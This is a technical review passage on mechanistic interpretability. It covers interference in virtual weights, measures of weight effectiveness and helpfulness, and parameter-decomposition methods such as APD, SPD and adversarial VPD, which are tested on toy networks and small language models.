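Both definitions are far too expensive for large models. With 10 million features, the table has 100 trillion entries, and an analyst would have to optimise them all or test them one by one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cheaper scores that multiply each virtual weight V by a measure of how often its two features are active together. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

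V × average of (source activation, counted only where the target is active).

A variant, TWERA, weights each case by how strongly the target activates. In an 18-layer research model, many more of the top-ranked connections for a "say a game name" feature were interpretable when ranked by TWERA than when ranked by size.

Ameisen and colleagues also sampled 1,000 features from that model and tracked their connections over about 150 million tokens. Even among positive virtual weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share connected features that were never active together. These connections almost certainly had no effect on those tokens, though they could matter on rarer text. Negative weights are harder to judge, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will never be active at the same time as the feature it suppresses. ERA and TWERA therefore miss strong suppression.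 TWERA can also rank a tiny weight highly because its two features often occur together.

Testing weights one at a time has a different weakness. Suppose two features are always active together at equal strength, and they connect to the same output with weights of 0.5 and −0.5. Removing either weight changes the output, so both may appear useful, but removing both changes nothing. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection and replaces the one-at-a-time test with a learned ranking. At each training step, the method keeps a random number of the highest-ranked weights, softly reduces the others, and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss.

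This ranking beat those based on size, ERA and TWERA on their own version of the network, which had 128 features in 16 dimensions. Keeping only the highest-ranked weights even gave a lower loss than keeping them all. This is good evidence that some interference weights are harmful as a group, though the network's compression matrix was fixed at random values, which may have made interference worse than a trained matrix would.

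### The virtual weights of a small transformer

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for the same effect in a trained language model. The model is a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream, 1,024 MLP neurons, four attention heads and 2.9 million parameters. It has no layer normalisation, so each path through it is a fixed product of matrices.

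They replaced the MLP neurons with the 4,096 features of a transcoder, a network that approximates an MLP layer using features that are rarely active. They calculated every virtual weight among the 4,096 tokens, 1,024 positions, 4,096 features and 4,096 output scores. The table gives the size of each family of connections and the maximum rank the architecture allows.

| Connection | Virtual weights (millions) | Maximum rank |
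|---|---|---|
| Token or position to output | 21.0 | 256 |
| Token or position to feature | 21.0 | 256 |
| Feature to output | 16.8 | 256 |
| Token or position to output, through attention | 83.9 | 64 per head |
| Token or position to feature, through attention | 83.9 | 64 per head |
| Query–key pairs | 104.9 | 64 per head |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters in the original model.

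One of these weights is a clear case of interference. The model can complete ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct virtual weight from "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. It connects two tokens, so a badly chosen feature cannot explain it.

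The model predicts "E" anyway because its three paths make different mistakes. The direct path, which includes the token's position, gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION". "E" is the only continuation that all three score fairly highly.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues scored virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's predictions. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that feeds the score of one output token, it equals

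½w² × average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activation of the source and p is the probability that the model gives the token.

A large weight can have almost no effect if its target is never plausible. Suppose a weight of 3 promotes a token whose probability is 0.000001, and a weight of 1 promotes a token whose probability is 0.2. When the source is active with s = 1, the first weight has an effectiveness of 0.0000045 and the second has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is nearly 18,000 times as large.

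Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the analyst removes the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative value. For weights that feed an output, removal changes the loss on one token by

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))), plus sw if the promoted token is the correct one.

With w = 1, s = 1 and p = 0.2, removing the weight raises the loss by 0.865 when the promoted token is correct and lowers it by 0.135 when it is not. The weight therefore helps if the token is correct more than 13.5% of the time that the source is active. "utions" is never correct after "IN", so that weight can only raise the loss.

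Turner and colleagues estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight from about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much more computation to measure for connections that do not lead directly to an output. Most weights also help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to determine whether a weight helps or hurts on average. They therefore measured helpfulness only for samples of weights and a few worked examples.

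Among the direct connections from "IN" to the outputs, "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the top weights. Sorting by effectiveness moved "T" to first and "E" to second, and the other leading tokens were also plausible upper-case continuations. The median weight in this group was about a third the size of the largest, but the median effectiveness was 10,000 times lower than the highest, so size alone gives little indication of which connections matter.

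Sorting weights by size worked well in other cases. For a feature for Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and promoted the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Sorting by effectiveness can also leave harmful weights mixed in with helpful ones. It did so for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, though it moved some misplaced Arabic-script tokens down the list.

The clearest example of misleading weight sizes is a feature that is active on line breaks in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come directly from token positions, but attention carries inputs from the same positions that nearly cancel them. The line-break token has only a weak positive weight. The feature relies on attention to indicate that the text is code, and on strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens to keep it inactive except on line breaks. Those negative weights were among the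 most effective and helpful inputs, so a ranking of positive weights by size would miss the mechanism.

### How many connections can be removed

Turner and colleagues measured the helpfulness of 1,111 weights from all six families to see whether these individual cases reflect a general pattern. The least effective weights were barely helpful or harmful. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training seems to correct seriously harmful connections but leave many slightly harmful ones in place.

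They then removed the least effective weights from the whole model and measured the loss on new text. The full model's loss was 3.38 nats per token (nats are the unit for losses based on natural logarithms).

| Weights kept | Number kept (millions) | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 | 0.0107 |
| 15% | 50 | 0.0702 |

Removing weights by magnitude did far more damage at every level. But even the smallest model in the table has about 17 times as many weights as the original transformer has parameters. Keeping only 1% of the weights, which would match the original's size, seriously damaged the model.

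A better ranking might not help much, because there may be too many helpful connections to read. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, and 12.7% had no effect at all. The 47.6% probably overstates how many connections are worth reading, since chance can decide the sign of measured helpfulness for weights with almost no effect, and about half of those would come out positive. Counting only weights whose confidence interval excludes zero still leaves tens of percent, or tens of millions of connections.

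The total helpfulness is much more concentrated. An estimated 2.43% of the weights, or about 8 million, account for 90% of the positive total, and 13.6% account for 99%. In the sample, the positive values summed to about 13 times the negative ones, so harmful weights are numerous but mostly have small effects. These totals come from removing weights one at a time, so they don't guarantee that a model with only those 8 million weights would work, since weights can cancel or compensate for one another.

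### Consequences for low-rank fits

A low-rank fit to a table of virtual weights can reproduce it perfectly without removing any interference. Suppose a network copies 100 features through 20 dimensions with the least possible total interference. The table then has 20 nonzero singular values, each equal to 5, and its energy (the sum of its squared entries) is 500. The 100 useful connections account for 100 of that, and interference accounts for the other 400. Truncating the table to rank 20 reproduces it exactly, including all the interference. Truncating it to rank 10 makes the useful connections harder to separate from interference, because it halves the average useful connection and reduces the useful share of the energy from 20% to roughly 10%.

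The usual penalties don't reliably isolate the useful connections. A rank penalty is lower for the table full of interference than for the identity matrix, which contains only the useful connections. A nuclear norm penalty can't distinguish the two, because the norm is 100 for both. A penalty on the size of individual entries would work here, because the useful entries are 1 and the others are typically 0.2, but it fails once the sizes overlap. For example, if a useful connection has strength 0.3 and an interference weight has strength 0.5, a lasso penalty of 0.4 deletes the first and keeps part of the second.

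Fitting a layer's outputs instead of its weights helps with connections whose sources are rarely active, because leaving them out adds little error. But the fit counts any change in the outputs as an error, even one that improves the predictions, so it preserves harmful connections that have a noticeable effect. Effectiveness also doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so the analyst has to measure the loss to identify harmful connections.

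Whether to remove interference weights depends on the purpose of the analysis. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. An analyst studying such failures would need to keep the interference weights. Olah and colleagues think it is probably safe to set them aside when the goal is to understand what a network has learned to do, though they are not fully convinced.

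### The search for a better basis

Turner and colleagues attribute the density of their model to its basis, the set of units whose connections they measured. They suspect that no method of scoring individual weights would do much better in this basis, but that the same model might be sparse in another. For example, tokens that end words might all promote tokens that begin new ones. With 1,000 tokens in each group and equally strong connections, this takes a million virtual weights. If the basis had one feature for "end of word" and another for "start of word", the same computation would take 2,001 weights, with 1,000 into the first feature, one between the two, and 1,000 out of the second.

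The table of a million equal weights in this example has rank one, so its SVD would immediately find the two groups. A method that scored the entries one at a time would instead find a million equally important connections. The SVD would work less well with many such groups in superposition, because it would mix them together.

Shone and Dunlap found that neurons rarely write two unrelated concepts at once, so neurons are another possible basis. Using them would avoid the transcoder's errors, but their virtual weights would still contain some interference because neurons share the residual stream.

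The transcoder is an important limitation of the results for this model. It reproduces the MLP imperfectly, and Turner and colleagues add the error back to the output as a correction that no virtual weight accounts for. Several of its features respond to unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too. A weight to or from one of these features can help when the feature responds to one thing and hurt when it responds to another, which could make the model look denser than it is.

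The percentages may also differ in larger models. This transformer saw only about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have reduced some of the harmful weights. Most current models have many layers and use layer normalisation, which makes the strength of a connection vary with the input. The evidence that interference exists in a trained language model is stronger than the evidence for how much there is, because the "IN" to "utions" connection depends on neither the transcoder nor the attention heads.

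## Decomposing weights into more components than their rank

One way to look for a better basis is to split the weights into rank-one pieces, as the SVD does, but without requiring the pieces to be perpendicular or limiting their number to the rank. In place of these restrictions, the network should need only a few of the pieces on any one input.

In the pentagon model, for example, the 2 by 5 matrix W has rank 2 but is also the sum of five rank-one pieces, w₁e₁ᵀ + … + w₅e₅ᵀ, where wᵢ is column i of W and eᵢ selects feature i. When only feature 1 is active, the other four pieces multiply an input of zero, so the network needs only the first. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, the network needs an average of 0.25 pieces per input from this decomposition, compared with at least 0.41 from the SVD, which has only two pieces.

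The second half of the model multiplies by Wᵀ, where the five directions overlap. When only feature 1 is active, the bias and the ReLU remove the interference from the other four pieces, so deleting all or part of those pieces does not change the output. Overlapping pieces can therefore have separate effects because of a later nonlinear function, and no method could discover this from W alone.

The methods in this section learn rank-one pieces, whereas the lasso described earlier selects from pieces that the analyst supplies. There are infinitely many ways to split a matrix into more pieces than its rank, so the pieces a method learns depend on the conditions it imposes on them.

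### Conditions on the pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) sets three conditions for decomposing a network's weights. The components must sum to the trained weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each component should be simple. Later methods also require the network to keep working when any combination of unused components is partly or fully removed.

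The added condition rules out pieces that have nothing to do with how the network works. Suppose a network multiplies every input by 2. We could write its weight as 2 + 2 − 2 and claim that even-numbered inputs use the first piece, odd-numbered inputs use the second, and no input uses the third. Removing all the unused pieces at once leaves a weight of 2 on every input, so this false description passes that test. But leaving one unused piece in place changes the weight to 4 or 0. With enough pieces, the same trick could give every training example its own piece, making the description a lookup table.

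The condition also makes explanations easier to combine. If one set of pieces explains the output on input A and another set explains it on input B, the two sets together must still give the right output on both.

To apply the condition, the two most recent methods train a second network to predict an importance g between 0 and 1 for each piece on each input. They then replace the weight matrix with

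W′ = Σ mₖuₖvₖᵀ, where mₖ = gₖ + (1 − gₖ)rₖ

and each rₖ can be any number from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays in full. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength, and one with importance 0.2 can fall to a fifth of its size but no lower. Training reduces the difference between the outputs of the masked and original networks while penalising Σgₖᵖ, so importances fall wherever the output allows it. Another penalty keeps the sum of the pieces close to W.

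With 1,000 unused pieces, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations to remove even without partial removal. The two methods differ mainly in which combinations they try.

### Attributions and gradients

In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which does not use masks. Each component is a complete set of weights for the network. For each batch, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then keeps a fixed number of the top contributors and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. A penalty on singular values, similar to the nuclear norm, favours low-rank components.

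APD found the five components of the pentagon and 40 components in a model that stores 40 features in ten dimensions. It also worked on a network that computes xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ) for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Each component in that network mostly computed the function for one input, even when the 50 neurons were spread over two layers. Some components also partly computed it for another input, and removing them caused large errors when that other input was active.

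APD uses too much memory for large networks because each component is as large as the whole network. It is also very sensitive to the number of components kept, and nobody knows the right number in advance for a real model.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, April 2025) proposed L3D, a method that decomposes gradients instead of weights. L3D measures the difference between the network's outputs on two random inputs and computes the gradient of that difference with respect to the weights. It then learns a set of low-rank directions in weight space so that, for each gradient, a few of the directions can approximately reconstruct it.

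L3D also recovered the pentagon's five mechanisms, though with a reconstruction error of 19%. In a network that computes linear combinations of ten features through five hidden units, L3D found one direction per feature with an error of 6.4%. The coefficients recovered from these directions closely matched the true ones (r² = 0.92). For a deeper network that squares each of five inputs, the error was 32%, partly because a setting allowed less than one direction per input on average.

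Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed one attention block of an 8-million-parameter language model trained on children's stories. Many of the 100 directions had a recognisable role, such as completing "Once upon", but the reconstruction error was 40%. L3D's directions do not have to sum to the weights, so they cannot be used to measure how much of a weight matrix they account for. Their more limited use is to identify small weight changes that affect particular inputs.

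### Random removal

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, June 2025) introduced SPD, which uses the masks described above and draws each rₖ at random. SPD splits weights into rank-one matrices, which take far less memory than APD's components. Its learned importances replace both APD's gradient estimates and its fixed number of active components.

The table compares the true columns of W with the components that APD and SPD found. Direction is the average cosine between each column and its best match, and length is the ratio of their sizes.

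| Toy model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

The components found by Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) were 7–11% too short. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) mostly avoids this shrinkage because it penalises how often the network needs a component, not how large the component is.

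SPD does not always use all the components available to it. Bushnaq and colleagues inserted a 2 by 2 identity matrix between the two halves of the pentagon model. One could split this matrix into one component per feature, because it equals 0.4 × (w₁w₁ᵀ + … + w₅w₅ᵀ). But when only feature 1 is active, its component supplies just 40% of the required output, and the other four supply the rest. Every input would therefore need all five components, which is worse than using two, and SPD correctly found two. APD failed on this model.

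In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, SPD split the input matrix into 100 pieces, one per function and twice the matrix's maximum rank. It split the output matrix into 50 pieces that were all active together, which amounts to a single component of rank 50. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poorly chosen number of active components. SPD's result is more plausible, since no nonlinear function follows the output matrix to remove the overlap between functions. But the researchers were unsure which result was correct before they ran SPD, so this toy model is weaker evidence of recovery than the pentagon, where the mechanisms are easy to derive by hand. Results on the versions with two and three layers also varied with the random seed.

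### Adversarial removal

Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination. Suppose 9,767 unused pieces each shift one output score by 0.01, with random signs. Together they typically shift it by about 1. Removing only the pieces with a negative effect leaves a shift of about 49.

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), published by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (May 2026), searches for such combinations during training. It uses gradient ascent to adjust the rₖ so that the masked network's output becomes as wrong as possible, then trains the pieces and importances to withstand this. It also uses random masks so that training does not focus only on the worst cases. In an otherwise identical run without the adversary, the loss was higher, especially when the masks nearly removed the unused pieces.

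VPD also penalises pieces that are needed for many inputs, because a rank-one piece is not always simple. In one theoretical network, eight independent circuits share the same source neurons, and the sum of their weights is still a rank-one matrix. The ordinary importance penalty does not favour separating them. VPD adds a penalty of roughly s log₂(1 + s) for a piece that is needed s times in a batch. The penalty is 666 for one piece needed 100 times and 567 in total for two pieces needed 50 times each, so it favours the split.

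Finally, VPD treats the difference between W and the sum of the pieces as an extra component that should be unnecessary for every input. The masks can remove this residual like any unused piece.

### Results on a language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million parameters, into up to 38,912 pieces, and left out the embeddings. By the end of training, 9,972 pieces were "alive", meaning their average importance exceeded one in a million. The model needed an average of 205 pieces per token position, or 2.1% of those alive.

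The table shows the model's loss, in nats per token, with different pieces in place and the residual removed. The last column gives the share of the original training compute at which the model had the same loss.

| Pieces kept | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal of unused pieces | 2.84 | 26.9% |
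| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23 nats, which makes perplexity 26% higher. The reduced model predicts text about as well as the original model did 12% of the way through training. The pieces with zero importance therefore still affect the model's predictions, and removing them all does more damage than removing random parts of them. A list of 205 pieces explains much of what the model does at a position but omits a good deal of what the model learned in the last 88% of training.

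The adversarial test gave worse results. Its masks could reduce only pieces that VPD had marked as unimportant, and each piece's mask had to be the same across all 128 sequences in a batch. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. This decomposition therefore does not meet the condition that any combination of unused pieces can be removed.

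Bushnaq and colleagues reasonably argue that requiring robustness to every mask would be too strict. In superposition, inactive circuits produce small amounts of interference, and an adversary could keep only the interference that pushes in one direction, as in the example with 9,767 pieces. But sharing masks across a batch is supposed to stop the adversary from exploiting the noise on individual inputs, so the failure at 160 steps probably reflects real defects as well. They also think that much greater robustness is possible.

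### What individual pieces do

Many pieces have a recognisable role. In layer 1 (the second of the four), one piece of the key weights responds to the word "it", another to newlines and end-of-text tokens, and one piece of the value weights to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Bushnaq and colleagues also tested whether a language model could pick out the odd example among others that activated the same piece. When they ignored importances below 0.1, it did about as well as it did with transcoder features.

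Most components of the attention weights span several heads. In layer 1, one query component and one key component together make tokens attend to recent tokens, most strongly in one head but also in others. Removing that query component sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query component had little effect. An SVD of each head's query-key product would have split this behaviour across separate decompositions.

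Bushnaq and colleagues also edited a piece that is active when the model predicts emoticons, adding the unembedding vector for "o" to its write direction. This made "o" more likely in emoticons but also somewhat affected other text. LoRA fine-tuning performed better, and they acknowledge that they picked a favourable example. The edit still supports their interpretation of the piece, because it changed the model's behaviour as they predicted.

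### Whether the result is low-rank

Each of the 24 matrices has a maximum rank of 768, for a total of 18,432. The table compares this limit with the number of alive pieces.

| Layer | Alive pieces | Maximum total rank | Ratio | Pieces used per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 4,608 | 80% | 44.6 |
| 1 | 848 | 4,608 | 18% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 1,943 | 4,608 | 42% | 49.5 |
| 3 | 3,472 | 4,608 | 75% | 92.0 |
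| All | 9,972 | 18,432 | 54% | 205.0 |

VPD can use more components than a matrix's rank, but in every layer it kept fewer alive than the combined maximum rank of the layer's matrices. A single MLP matrix in layer 0 or 3 could still have more alive components than its maximum rank of 768. No matrix in layer 1 does, because the query, key, value and output matrices have 15, 48, 226 and 97 alive components, which leaves 462 for the two MLP matrices together.

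The alive pieces of layer 1 contain about 2.4 million numbers, compared with 7.1 million in the original matrices. This difference does not by itself show substantial low-rank structure, because "alive" describes how often the model needs a piece, not how large the piece is. The pieces have to sum to W, so the 28,940 dead ones may contain much of its energy. In the pentagon model, the surplus pieces shrank to almost nothing because the other pieces already summed to W exactly. The weight matrices of a trained language model also have a bulk of small singular values, and any part of it missing from the alive pieces must be in the dead pieces or the residual.

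The 15 alive pieces of the layer 1 query matrix sum to a matrix of rank at most 15, so by the Eckart–Young theorem they cannot approximate the query matrix better than its 15 largest singular components do. The dead pieces and the residual together must therefore account for at least the energy in the other 753 singular values. In a random matrix of this size, the 15 largest components hold less than 8% of the energy. A trained query matrix would have a larger share in its leading components, but perhaps still a minority.

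The residual is small, with a mean squared entry of 0.0000024, or about 0.6% of the weights' energy if the trained weights have a typical size of 0.02. It cannot be zero if the query and key matrices have full rank, because Bushnaq and colleagues allowed only 512 pieces for each matrix. In a random square matrix of the same size, 512 pieces would have to leave out the smallest third of the singular components, which holds about 3% of the energy.

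A direct test would be to delete the dead pieces and the residual, keep every alive piece at full strength on all inputs, and measure the loss. If the loss stayed near 2.72, the layer 1 query matrix would need a rank of at most 15 on this data, however large the deleted part is. The losses reported above can't show this, because the 2.72 was measured with the dead pieces included, and the 2.94 was measured with alive pieces also left out at the positions where the model doesn't need them.

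The number of alive pieces is also not a count of mechanisms. A piece that is fully important on fewer than one position in a million counts as dead, so the count misses very rare features. A piece can also combine several mechanisms, which would make the count too low. However, the count depends little on the number of pieces allowed. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied that number from half to four times the original, the number of alive pieces, under a slightly different definition of "alive", stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the number allowed.

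### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers with either VPD's active pieces or transcoders. For the same number of active units, VPD raised the loss less. But they had trained VPD on the model's final output, and the transcoders in the usual way, to reproduce the activations at each layer.

When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, VPD no longer outperformed them. The best transcoders raised the loss by 0.18 with 32 active features per layer and by about 0.23 with 16, while VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42.

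These transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. Those trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5 when they received inputs altered by the earlier transcoders. Those trained on altered inputs raised it by 1.6 to 2.2 when they received original ones. VPD's result hardly changed between the two conditions. This suggests that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which lowers the loss without reproducing what each MLP computes. VPD is therefore better for finding out how the weights work, but not for getting the lowest loss from a fixed number of active units.

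### Uniqueness and stability

No theorem guarantees that only one set of components meets the conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues compared runs with different random seeds by matching each component to its closest counterpart in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions, 0.52 for read directions and 0.28 for whole components. Before training, they were 0.13, 0.13 and 0.01. The runs therefore share some structure, but a typical component from one run has no close copy in another. Transcoders trained on the final output were no more stable, at 0.35 to 0.44, while those trained in the usual way reached 0.61 to 0.81.

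Some disagreement between runs is harmless. For example, the two pieces of the 2 by 2 identity are always active together, so they can rotate without changing their sum. If such rotations caused most of the disagreement, grouping pieces that are active together should make the runs agree much better. Grouping raised the average similarity only to 0.32, although Bushnaq and colleagues had not tuned the grouping carefully.

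The instability also weakens one argument that VPD does not split features. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57% for transcoders. A match was defined as a cosine above 0.5, and the pattern held at other thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. But even runs of the same size have an average best match of only about 0.5, so many pieces may have had no match at all. The flat count of alive pieces is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting.

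A network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, an analyst could still use one to predict the effect of an edit, but could not claim that its components are the network's own units. Repeating the decomposition with several seeds would show which components are stable enough to interpret individually.

### Weights that do not add

Every method that requires its pieces to sum to W assumes that mechanisms combine by addition. The earlier example with h = x₁ − x₂, in which a single weight of 2 doubles both features, does not fit this assumption. Suppose one piece should handle x₁ and another x₂. The first piece needs a weight of 2 to work regardless of what happens to the second. The second must then have a weight of 0 for the two to sum to 2. VPD would therefore return one piece that serves both features, and penalising frequent use could not separate them.

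Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice. Some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the input pointed along the read direction and the other when it pointed the opposite way. The frequency penalty can separate such computations only if the weights are a sum of separate parts, one for each computation.

Knowing which pieces are active also doesn't show how they interact. An MLP's down matrix takes its input from neurons, each of which applies a nonlinear function to the combined output of all the up matrix's pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence between pieces with gradients, but they acknowledge that the resulting graphs cannot compute the model's output. In a rough test, most strong interactions fell within groups of related pieces or involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly all the others. If that holds up, an analyst would need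 to study far fewer interactions than there are pairs of pieces.

### Cost and alternatives

The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the language model. VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with 52 billion for the language model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training the importance network alone took about twice as much compute as training the language model. This ratio might fall for larger language models, but no one has shown that VPD works on a model with billions of parameters.

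Weight-sparse training avoids decomposing a finished network. Developers force most weights to zero during training, so that each unit has few connections and a person can follow them directly. Sparse weights can still have high rank. The identity matrix, for example, is mostly zeros but has full rank. The main limitation is that researchers explain a new network, which may work differently from an existing dense one and may need to be larger to perform as well.

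A complete account of a network may also be more than most safety work needs. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks, which had proved difficult, to safety work that can be useful within 18 months. Parameter decomposition could also serve narrower goals. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying VPD to one kind of input, or only to the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Either could take much less compute than decomposing the whole model, but they have not yet tested either.
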